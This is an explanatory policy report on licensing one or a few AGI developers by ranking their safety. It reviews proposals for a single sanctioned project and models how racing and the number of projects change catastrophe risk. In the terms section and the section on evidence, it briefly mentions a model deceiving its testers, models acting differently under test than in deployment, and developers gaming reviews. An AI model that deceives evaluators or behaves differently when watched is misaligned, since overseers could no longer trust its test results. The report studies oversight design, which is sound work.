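# Choosing among rival AGI projects by comparative safety review

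## What a comparative safety review of AGI projects would be

In a comparative safety review of artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects, a public authority would rank the companies trying to build AGI by how safely they go about it, and would license only the best one, or the best few, to continue. Most licensing uses a fixed standard instead of a ranking. Every airline or drug maker that meets the standard, for example, gets its permit. Whether AGI development calls for ranking depends partly on how dangerous several simultaneous projects would be, and partly on whether any authority could tell the safer ones from the rest.

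Suppose five developers apply for a single licence to train more capable systems. Each submits a training plan for its next system, test results for its current ones and an account of its security. The authority reads the submissions, inspects the sites and scores the projects 81, 78, 74, 66 and 59 out of 100. The developer that scored 81 gets the licence, and the other four must stop training more capable systems, even the one that scored 78. If the authority had instead licensed every project that reached a pass mark, three developers would have continued with a mark of 70 and none with a mark of 85. A ranking produces a winner however low the scores are, so unless the authority also sets a minimum score, it may license an unsafe project because the other four were worse.

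### The terms

AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A system that could do every job in both a law firm and a physics department would qualify. The public models of late 2026 fall short of that on at least some office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six of them real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

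A frontier project is an organisation's effort to train and run AI systems at or near the most capable level yet reached, such as Anthropic's work on its Claude models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model by its danger, as a highly capable general model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon.

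A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as running a bank. Anderljung and colleagues write that firms in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking usually get permission first, then report regularly and follow safety rules. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

In a threshold review, the authority approves every applicant that meets a fixed standard. A driving test works this way, since a good driver passes even if other candidates drive better. In a comparative review, the authority ranks the applicants and approves only the best one or few, as a jury does when it picks one design for a bridge. An exclusive licence is a permission that shuts out other applicants once one has it, like the right to run a town's only ferry. A government could grant such a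 licence without comparing the applicants' merit, for example by auction or by lot.

Information asymmetry means that the developer knows things about its project's safety that the reviewer does not. For example, an engineer may have seen a model deceive its testers in an internal trial that the application doesn't mention. Gaming means raising a review score without becoming correspondingly safer, as when a developer trains its model on the questions reviewers will ask. Capability testers already have to guard against an accidental version of this, in which test questions leak into training data. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, now bases 60% of its main index on private test sets or answers it withholds.

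### The field in December 2026

The leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stands first with 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine evaluations covering coding, science, office work and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra follows at about 62, based on its five-point gain over its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are behind. When Artificial Analysis launched the current index in late October, nobody outside the leading three scored above 50; Moonshot's best model had 46, and the best from DeepSeek and Z.ai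 had 32. The order at the top is less certain than these scores suggest. Epoch AI's separate capabilities index also has Fable 5.2 in front, at 174 against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But Epoch AI gives only a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is really more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first on another benchmark, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues built from 206 professional tasks (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). All of these rankings measure capability, and a safety ranking could be quite different.

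### What a scheme has to settle

The designers of such a review have to decide what the licence covers, who may apply, what evidence counts, how many licences to grant, how long they last, and what happens to the losing projects' staff, chips and models.

The licence can cover a developer, a single training run, a finished model, or the model's release to the public. Licensing the release is closest to how governments treat new drugs. Anderljung and colleagues think licensing at release may come too late for the most dangerous systems, because thieves can steal a model before then and developers use models internally first. Approval at the development stage is less common, though the United States requires it for experimental aircraft and makes most holders of certain dangerous pathogens register. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, extends licensing to the hardware. In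 Smith's illustration, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it.

This choice matters more when the licence is exclusive. If the authority ranks releases, all five developers can still build AGI, but four of them cannot sell it. That does little good if the danger is theft or what the systems do inside the company. If the authority ranks developers before training starts, it stops the other four before they build AGI, but it has to judge unbuilt systems from plans, past conduct and older models.

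The review also needs a rule for which projects are eligible. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained using around 10^26 operations, which was perhaps more computation than anyone had used by 2023. They said their definition was not precise enough for regulation. A slightly misplaced cutoff would cause some unnecessary paperwork in a threshold review, but in a ranking it can change the winner. A small, careful laboratory might come top and hold the only licence, but lack the money or chips to use it. The authority's territory also limits who applies, though chips are less geographically scattered than developers. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

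Smith would look at evidence on information security, tests for dangerous capabilities during and after training, and monitoring once the model is in use. Anderljung and colleagues would add scrutiny by outside experts. For a threshold review, the authority can set a separate minimum on each of these. To rank projects, it has to combine them, so it must decide how much good security makes up for limited testing, and the weights it chooses can determine the result. Capability rankings have the same difficulty in a milder form. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of its index each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and at the October launch six different models each led at least one of the nine evaluations. Different weights could well have put another model on top. Some of the evidence may also mislead because models can behave differently in testing than in deployment,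 as Anderljung and colleagues point out.

If the authority grants only one licence, it has no fallback should the winner disappoint. With two or three, it can keep comparing the holders and move work to a runner-up, but some of the race would continue. It could also keep the right to grant none.

The past autumn shows how quickly a licence could go out of date. In early September Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). On 28 October Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and within three weeks three newer models had passed it. Some of the climb may reflect a change in the index, because Artificial Analysis had replaced several of its tests the day before. Still, on the new tests Carbon scored nine points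 more than Google's previous best model. Safety habits presumably change more slowly than scores, but a licence rests on a judgement about particular systems, and a one-year licence would outlast several generations of them. A very short licence also has a drawback, because a winner that must defend its place every few months is still under pressure to race.

The authority would also have to deal with the losing projects. Their staff could join the winner, which would gather the field's safety researchers in one place along with everyone else, or they could leave for a country without the rule. The authority could let the losers rent their chips to the winner or use them to serve existing customers, but if the losers kept using the chips, somebody would have to check that they weren't training models. Finished models are the hardest part. Running a model costs far less than making it, so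 one in storage remains worth stealing. An order to stop also can't recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on the open internet. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best of these open models is only six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity.

### Natural and imposed scarcity

Two radio stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same city interfere with each other. A regulator with one frequency and five applicants has to refuse four of them, even if all five would run excellent stations, which is why broadcasting regulators came to hold hearings to decide which applicant was best. AGI projects don't interfere with each other in this way. Anthropic and Google already train models at the same time, so AGI licences would be scarce only because the authority limited them. Computing power is the nearest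 thing to a natural limit, but its supply is growing fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A radio applicant who loses can dispute the ranking but can hardly ask for a second station on the same channel, because the two would interfere. The AGI developer that scored 78 can ask for a second licence, since no physical limit rules one out. To refuse, the authority would have to show that a second project adds more danger than it removes.

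There is a reasonable argument for that, because the projects do interfere with one another through competition. A developer whose rival is a few weeks behind has a reason to cut its testing short, and if an accident at any one project could harm everybody, each additional project adds another chance of such an accident. The strength of the argument depends on how developers behave under pressure and how likely such accidents are, both of which are much harder to measure than radio interference.

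Imposed scarcity is also harder to maintain than the physical scarcity of radio channels. An unlicensed radio station causes interference that reveals it, but an unlicensed training run does not disturb the licensed project, so inspectors have to search for it. Every losing project would also have a reason to lobby for a second AGI licence, and then a third, and could succeed because there is no physical limit like the one that stops two stations from sharing a channel.

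### The case for and the case against

Supporters can say that a fixed standard gives a developer no reason to be safer than it requires, whereas a ranking rewards every further improvement, because a rival may have made one too. Once the authority has awarded a single licence, the winner can pause for months to fix a problem without losing its lead to another licensed company, and the authority can send all its inspectors to one project. The authority also doesn't need to know in advance how safe is safe enough. That could be an advantage because the science of evaluation is, as Smith wrote in 2024, "very much in its infancy", and it may be easier to tell which of two projects is more careful than whether either is careful enough.

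Opponents can reply that the authority would rely largely on what the applicants tell it. Smith notes that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning, which is found in industry and universities. Anderljung and colleagues warn that such a gap can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Because the winner would gain the sole right to build AGI, every applicant would have a very strong incentive to game the score. The award would also give one company, and the officials who chose it, a power that no domestic competitor could check. Smith fears that even ordinary licensing could lock in the dominance of a few firms if the rules are too heavy. If the authority chose badly, the better project would be one of the four it had closed, and that project's staff would have left and its chips would have gone to others.

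## Proposals to let one chosen project build AGI

Since 2023, researchers have drawn up several plans in which one project builds AGI and the others stop. In most, governments first decide to have a single project, then either hire companies to run it or set up a new organisation. None starts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing to show which is safest. The plans are still relevant to a comparative review because they address two of its hardest practical questions, who would choose the builder and how to stop everybody else.

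### Who would build

The most exclusive plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that a group of countries set up, by treaty, the only facility in the world with the right to develop advanced AI. They think auditing a finished system comes too late because a model's abilities can grow quickly during training, so they want overseers who can monitor training at every stage and abort it. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, but would have no part in building AGI. MAGIC would hire individual researchers, check their backgrounds, and have them work at a closed site on computers cut off from the internet. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, presents MAGIC as a replacement for the current race between corporations.

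*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran an early global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract AGI development to one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for a lead long enough that the project could pause for a few months at a dangerous point. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

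In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, organised somewhat like the programme that builds the F-35 fighter. The partners would begin by jointly funding one computing cluster and training one model, and would pay for the next cluster only if the first went well. Belfield expected a leading cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, which is one reason to share the cost.

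In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should take control.

The open global investment model, proposed in 2025, would leave AGI development to ordinary corporations. People and governments around the world could buy shares, so foreign rivals would have a financial stake in the leading company and some say in its decisions. In one version a single company leads with government help, and in the other several companies compete, much as they do now. Part of the reasoning is that courts and investors already defend property rights, so those rights may hold up better under strain than a new institution created for AGI.

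### How the builder would be chosen

MAGIC starts from nothing, so it never has to choose between projects. For choosing its staff, Hausenloy and colleagues list expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and a fair spread of nationalities as considerations. They concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. An authority could compare those labs and move work to the more careful ones, though Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss this. They expect the network to be harder to secure and control than a single lab.

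In Forethought's draft treaty, choosing a lab is a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. Votes depend on investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that keep to the rules 10%, while later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore veto any lab, since everyone else together would have only 48%. It could not easily choose one alone, and even with all eight other founders it would have 67%, just above the two thirds needed.

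That arithmetic changes if companies buy the shares on offer, because companies get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pick the lab by itself. The main text of the proposal prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the nine founders, or six, to agree. The draft treaty omits that condition, perhaps by oversight. Neither version sets criteria for the choice, so a government could vote for the lab that promised to build the most data centres on its territory rather than the safest one.

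The original Intelsat did have criteria for choosing builders. Its 1971 agreement required it to hold open international tenders and give each contract to the bidder that offered the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. This comparison was easier than the one an AGI authority would face. Intelsat's engineers knew what a satellite had to do, and a satellite that failed in orbit cost money without endangering the public. The losing bidders could also go on building satellites for other customers. An AGI tender would have to make safety an explicit part of quality. Delivery time would be an awkward criterion, because the bidder that promises AGI soonest may be the least safe.

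Belfield leaves the choice of private partners to the participating states, as part of their first agreement. His analogy is the F-35 programme, which has one lead contractor, Lockheed Martin, and many smaller ones in several countries. The Pentagon picked Lockheed in 2001, after Lockheed and Boeing had each built and flown a demonstration aircraft. Flight tests are much better evidence than a written application, but a faulty demonstration aircraft can do only limited damage, and a faulty AGI might do far more. Two AI developers would therefore have to compete with their existing, less capable models.

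Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario begins after the project has been chosen, so it has no selection step. She notes that the Defense Production Act, a US law, allows the executive to compel private companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Officials could perhaps name a company without holding a contest.

In the single-company version of open global investment, the favoured company either exists already or is newly listed on the stock market, but the proposal leaves open which company it should be. Investors would partly make that choice by deciding where to put their money, and they might avoid a reckless company if they expected an accident to ruin it. But the share price is a poor guide to safety, because shareholders bear only part of the harm from an accident that affects everybody.

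### What would stop everyone else

MAGIC's member states would ban training runs outside the project above a set amount of computation, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had already used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, so the limit was a twentieth of the computation used for a model already on public sale. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit. They already record the size of their customers' jobs and could refuse any above it. Later, member states would track advanced chips and withhold them, along with the equipment for making them, from countries that stayed outside MAGIC or broke its rules.

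Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of this proposal. As algorithms improve, people can get the same capability from less computation, so member states would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary users of computing under the ban. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the proposal and what laws it would need.

Forethought sets its limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations, and allows exceptions. A member country could exceed the limit with the project's approval if it accepted oversight to verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A company that lost the contract could thus keep training large models for other purposes. This is a useful idea for a comparative review, since the runners-up would not have to close. However, someone would have to judge whether a model that is good at programming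 is also good at AI research, and the two abilities are hard to separate.

Countries that didn't join would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty, as long as they refrained from large training runs and from cyberattacks on members. Members would stop all trade in AI with any country that broke these conditions. China could join, but not as a founder. It is doubtful that China would accept a minority share in a project that the United States largely controls, and a plan to stop all other projects depends a good deal on whether it would.

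Belfield explicitly avoids a ban and instead proposes that chip makers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. After using the chips to train a model, the partnership could resell them to licensed companies in the participating countries and buy the next generation. Developers outside the partnership could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models. They would keep the chips they already had and fall behind gradually as those aged. The restriction on chip sales comes in the fourth of five phases, after the pilot project and at least one round of expansion, so the race would go on for years before anyone tried to end it. Belfield proposes going slowly so that governments and companies could build up trust without making one enormous commitment at the start.

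The Defense Production Act might offer a faster way to make one US project the only one building AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. On this reading, the government could take the available computing power for its own project, effectively banning rivals without nationalising them. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, as a way to make companies fill government orders first. On his reading, a developer that wasn't chosen would have to wait for its chips but would not have to stop.

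These four plans all rely on controlling computing power, and would weaken if developers learned to train dangerous systems with much less of it. The single-company version of open global investment relies partly on money instead. Governments would help the chosen corporation with subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, and might restrict its competitors' access to chips. The corporation could then buy its competitors, and the government would agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. Unlike the other plans, a purchase would deal with the losing projects' staff, chips and finished models all at once. But the owners would have to agree to sell, and a laboratory that believed it was close to AGI would ask an enormous price. The version with several companies favours no corporation and requires nobody to stop.

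### How safety enters the plans

All five plans apply safety standards to whichever project gets built. They don't use safety to decide between projects.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and try to make provably safe versions of them. It would move on to more capable models only if that succeeded, and would otherwise stop building and wait for a research breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence supports the safer designs they have in mind, so the wait could be long.

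Hastings-Woodhouse works out the internal checks in the most detail. Her technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would present one before training, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and each time they wanted to give it access to more systems, data or computing power. A board of technical experts would judge each case, and work could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Congress would have to grant the board its powers for them to have legal force. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

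The safety case has to meet a fixed standard. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to American nuclear regulation, which requires evidence that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. She doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight case for very advanced AI before it can be trained, and concludes that pauses are likely. A purely comparative review could not lead to a pause, because some project would always rank first.

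Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that a single project could hold to its standard when competing companies might not. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A project with no domestic competitor could fix one set of limits and keep to them. This argument for exclusivity applies even if the winner is no safer than the others when it gets the licence. It is weaker when there are foreign rivals, as she recognises. She warns that fear of an adversary could tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive.

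An internal board would probably know more about the chosen project than an outside regulator knows about a private company. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, staff would have to report dangerous capabilities to the board, an audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team, and could object anonymously through a representative. This should help the board learn what staff know, although it would still depend on engineers who want their project to succeed. The board would also have no other developers to compare the project with, whereas a reviewer of several projects who sees one developer catch a fault can ask why the others missed it.

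Under Forethought's draft treaty, a model is safe if the project has tested it extensively, to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it can't help anyone carry out a catastrophic attack. Member states would vote on when to release a model and agree on a policy for how safety measures should grow with capability. The definition covers finished models, so it would be of limited use for choosing a contractor.

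Belfield compares three types of AGI project (private, national and allied) on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first for safety, the national project second and the private one last, mostly because an allied project would be under less pressure, with a clearer lead, and several governments would have to agree to any risky step. He ranks the national project first for security, and for feasibility his order is private, national, allied. His argument about institutions is reasonable, but it doesn't help in choosing between Anthropic and Google, which are both private. It also assumes that the average project of each type is what matters, though a careful company could easily be safer than a badly run alliance.

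Under open global investment, the host government could block unsafe products and could halt development of more advanced models until a company met certain standards. This threshold review works the same way with one company or several.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Developers could also choose the project themselves. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

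The charter contains a safety test, but OpenAI would apply it itself, and a rival either passes or fails. The comparison between projects is about speed, since the rival has to be ahead. A much safer project that was a year behind would get no help, and OpenAI would keep competing with it. OpenAI also did not settle what it would do if two rivals qualified. Because the promise binds only OpenAI, the other developers could keep racing after it withdrew.

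The idea still has some merit. OpenAI's engineers face the same technical problems as their rivals and could probably judge a safety claim better than most officials. If they merged their work into the leading project, nobody would need to police them afterwards. But they would be judging a competitor whose success would cost them a great deal of money, and they could easily decide that the competitor was not quite careful enough.

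It is unclear whether the promise still stands, so it would be unwise to rely on it. On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which its chief executive (Altman, 2026) mentions neither the charter nor stepping aside. Euronews (2026) reported the omission the next day. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. He also promises to be open about when and why the principles change, but he doesn't explain this change. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, with the promise in it.

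The company's most recent proposal is closer to ordinary licensing. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. All the leading labs would accept the same limits, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is an argument against choosing a single winner. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and that they say OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The worry about racing is the same as in 2018, but the remedy is different. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first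 limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

### Assembling a comparative scheme

None of these proposals ranks rival projects on safety and licenses only the winner, so the full scheme has to be assembled from parts of existing ones. A separate auction design rewards the safer of two competing models, but it does not choose a sole builder of AGI.

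A group of governments could set up a body with voting rules like those Forethought proposes and invite bids, as Intelsat did. Each developer would submit safety cases for its current models and a plan for the next one. The body would reject every bid that falls below a minimum standard and rank the rest. The winner would get the contract and, as in Belfield's proposed partnership, first claim on new chips, while the others could train models only below a limit on computation. A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes would then check the winner at each stage and could stop it.

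Most of these parts exist at least on paper, but a method for ranking the projects does not. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge whether a single safety case holds up, which is already difficult. To compare two, reviewers would have to weigh arguments that may have little in common. One developer might show that its model can't do anything dangerous, and another that its model could but that its monitoring would catch the attempt. Forethought's two-thirds vote would settle a disagreement between governments about which case is better, but it would not make their choice better informed.

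The table sets out what each proposal provides and the main step it leaves open.

| Proposal | Who builds AGI | What stops the others | Step left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A new treaty organisation | A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations | How to get governments to agree to the ban |
| Forethought's Intelsat-style project | One or more companies under contract | Approval for runs above 10^27 operations, and exclusion from AI trade | The criteria for choosing the company |
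| Centralised US project | The US government | Possibly government control of computing power | Which companies or teams would do the work |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments with private partners | Priority for the partnership in buying new chips | How to pick the lead partner |
| Open global investment, one company | A corporation with shareholders worldwide | Buyouts, chip restrictions and state help for the leader | Which company governments should favour |
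| OpenAI's charter clause | A safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Only OpenAI's own promise to stop competing | Who checks that the rival is safe |

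## How much safety choosing the best project could buy

If an authority licenses the safest of five AGI projects and closes the other four, it removes four possible sources of catastrophe, and the remaining project should be safer than a typical one. Only the second benefit depends on a good review, because the authority would get the first even if it chose the project at random.

### A worked example

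Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a safety level S, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and causes a catastrophe with probability 5% × 2^(−S). A project of average safety then has a 5% risk, one that is a standard deviation safer has 2.5%, and one that is a standard deviation less safe has 10%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for an AI catastrophe, as Gan notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), though these estimates cover AI as a whole, not a single project.

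The average risk is 5% × e^((ln 2)²/2), or 6.4%. It is above 5% because careless projects add more danger than careful ones remove. This is the risk if the authority picks one project at random. If all five projects go ahead and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.064)^5, or 28%.

The value of a review depends on its score validity, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is the correlation between a project's review score and its true safety. A review with ρ = 1 ranks the projects perfectly, and one with ρ = 0 does no better than a lottery. Let Z be the score, rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True safety is then

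S = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × N,

where N is an independent standard normal variable that stands for everything the reviewers missed. N averages zero whatever the score, so a project with score Z has an expected safety of ρZ. The highest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.163. The top scorer's expected safety is therefore 1.163ρ, or 0.58 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.93 when ρ is 0.8. To get the winner's risk, one has to average 5% × 2^(−S) over all the safety levels the winner might have.

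| Projects that run | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five | 28% |
| The two top scorers, ρ = 0.5 | 9% |
| One picked by lot | 6.4% |
| The top scorer, ρ = 1/3 | 4.8% |
| The top scorer, ρ = 0.5 | 4.1% |
| The top scorer, ρ = 0.8 | 3.1% |
| The top scorer, ρ = 1 | 2.5% |

Cutting five projects to one chosen by lottery lowers the risk by almost 22 percentage points. Choosing that project by review instead lowers it by another 2.3 points if ρ is 0.5, or 3.3 points if ρ is 0.8. So roughly nine tenths of the gain comes from having fewer projects. Granting a second licence would add more risk than replacing the review with a lottery.

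The review looks more useful if the authority has already decided to grant only one licence. With ρ at 0.8, it halves the risk of the one project that runs, which would justify a very expensive review. The review is also more useful if projects differ more in safety. If each standard deviation of safety changed the risk fourfold instead of twofold, a project picked by lot would carry a risk of about 12%, and the top scorer at ρ = 0.5 about 5%. Running all five would carry a risk of 46%, so most of the gain would still come from closing projects. I know of no measurement of either the spread or ρ for AGI projects, but studies of how much reviewers agree in research funding give some idea of how high ρ could be.

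The example also treats each project's safety as fixed. If competition for the licence made every project one standard deviation safer, the risk from each would halve, which is about the same reduction a good review achieves by choosing among projects.

### Risks that projects share

AGI projects use similar methods and might all fail for the same reason, in which case their accidents would not be independent. In the extreme case, one unknown fact about the technology determines how much care every project needs, and a catastrophe follows if any running project takes less care than that. The joint risk from five projects then equals the risk from the least safe one, which is 12.5%, instead of the 28% it would be if accidents were independent. The risk from each project on its own is unchanged.

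Closing four projects at random now removes about 6 points, and choosing the top scorer at ρ = 0.5 still removes another 2.3, so a little under three quarters of the gain comes from having fewer projects. The real case is presumably somewhere between independence and this extreme. If the projects shared all their risks and were also equally safe, neither closing four of them nor choosing which one to keep would reduce the risk.

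### The race to be first

So far we have assumed that a project's risk does not depend on how many rivals it has. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a race changes that risk.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish, so their precautions don't affect the risk from the winner's AI. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a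 disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

A team that trims its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as capability matters more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a leader with a narrow lead takes very few precautions.

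With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking (high μ). At μ = 8, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five, because the winner out of five is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. The race also usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more, though at low μ and low enmity it can be safer if capabilities are public rather than private.

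If teams do behave like this, the worked example understates the gain from closing projects, because the remaining project would also become safer. The model also gives an authority some reason to keep what it learns about applicants' capabilities confidential, since a developer that discovers it is a close second may start taking fewer safety precautions.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) disputes the result on knowledge. It adds luck to the race, so the team with the highest c − s is more likely to win but not certain to. With two competing states, the race is then safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead almost settles the outcome. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain little from cutting corners if luck may decide the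 race anyway. The race is still at least as safe when states know neither capability as when each knows only its own.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the firms won't race forever, even without a regulator. But if each can hide its latest progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. This model seems closer to the situation of AI developers than one in which each team chooses its precautions once, because developers have many chances to react to each other. If so, an authority should probably disclose more about capabilities.

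There is also disagreement about how the number of developers affects safety. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every competitor finishes with a usable technology and that the least restrained one determines the risk for all. Each competitor then matches the most reckless one, because holding back alone loses ground without making anyone safer. A single developer is safest. Two are the most reckless, at least when winning is worth little compared with avoiding catastrophe. Adding more rivals reduces recklessness because a small cut in precautions is less likely to change who wins. In this model, an authority that licenses two developers as a compromise between one and many could be choosing the most dangerous number.

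*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a different result from Polborn's a year earlier. In its model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capability. An authority would be doing something similar if it gave the losers' chips to the winner. In the model, though, giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms there are.

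Gan models the pressure to race. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two competing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. He assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so the risk rises only because labs go faster, whereas in the worked example it rises only because more labs mean more chances of an accident. A common rule that sets the best pace for the three labs jointly cuts the risk to 6%, and by the same formulas a sole licence holder with no rivals would choose that pace for itself. The figures are illustrative, and the 75% is one group's judgement. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would give even a sole licence holder a reason to hurry.

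### Losers that carry on

All these gains assume that the losing projects stop. Suppose that in the worked example, with ρ at 0.5, one of the four losers moves abroad and continues as carefully as before. The total risk rises from 4.1% to about 11%. If the move also doubles that project's risk, perhaps because it has lost staff and is in a hurry, the total is about 17%. If all four losers carry on at double their former risk, the total reaches 47%, compared with 28% without the scheme, and no improvement in the review could make up for that increase.

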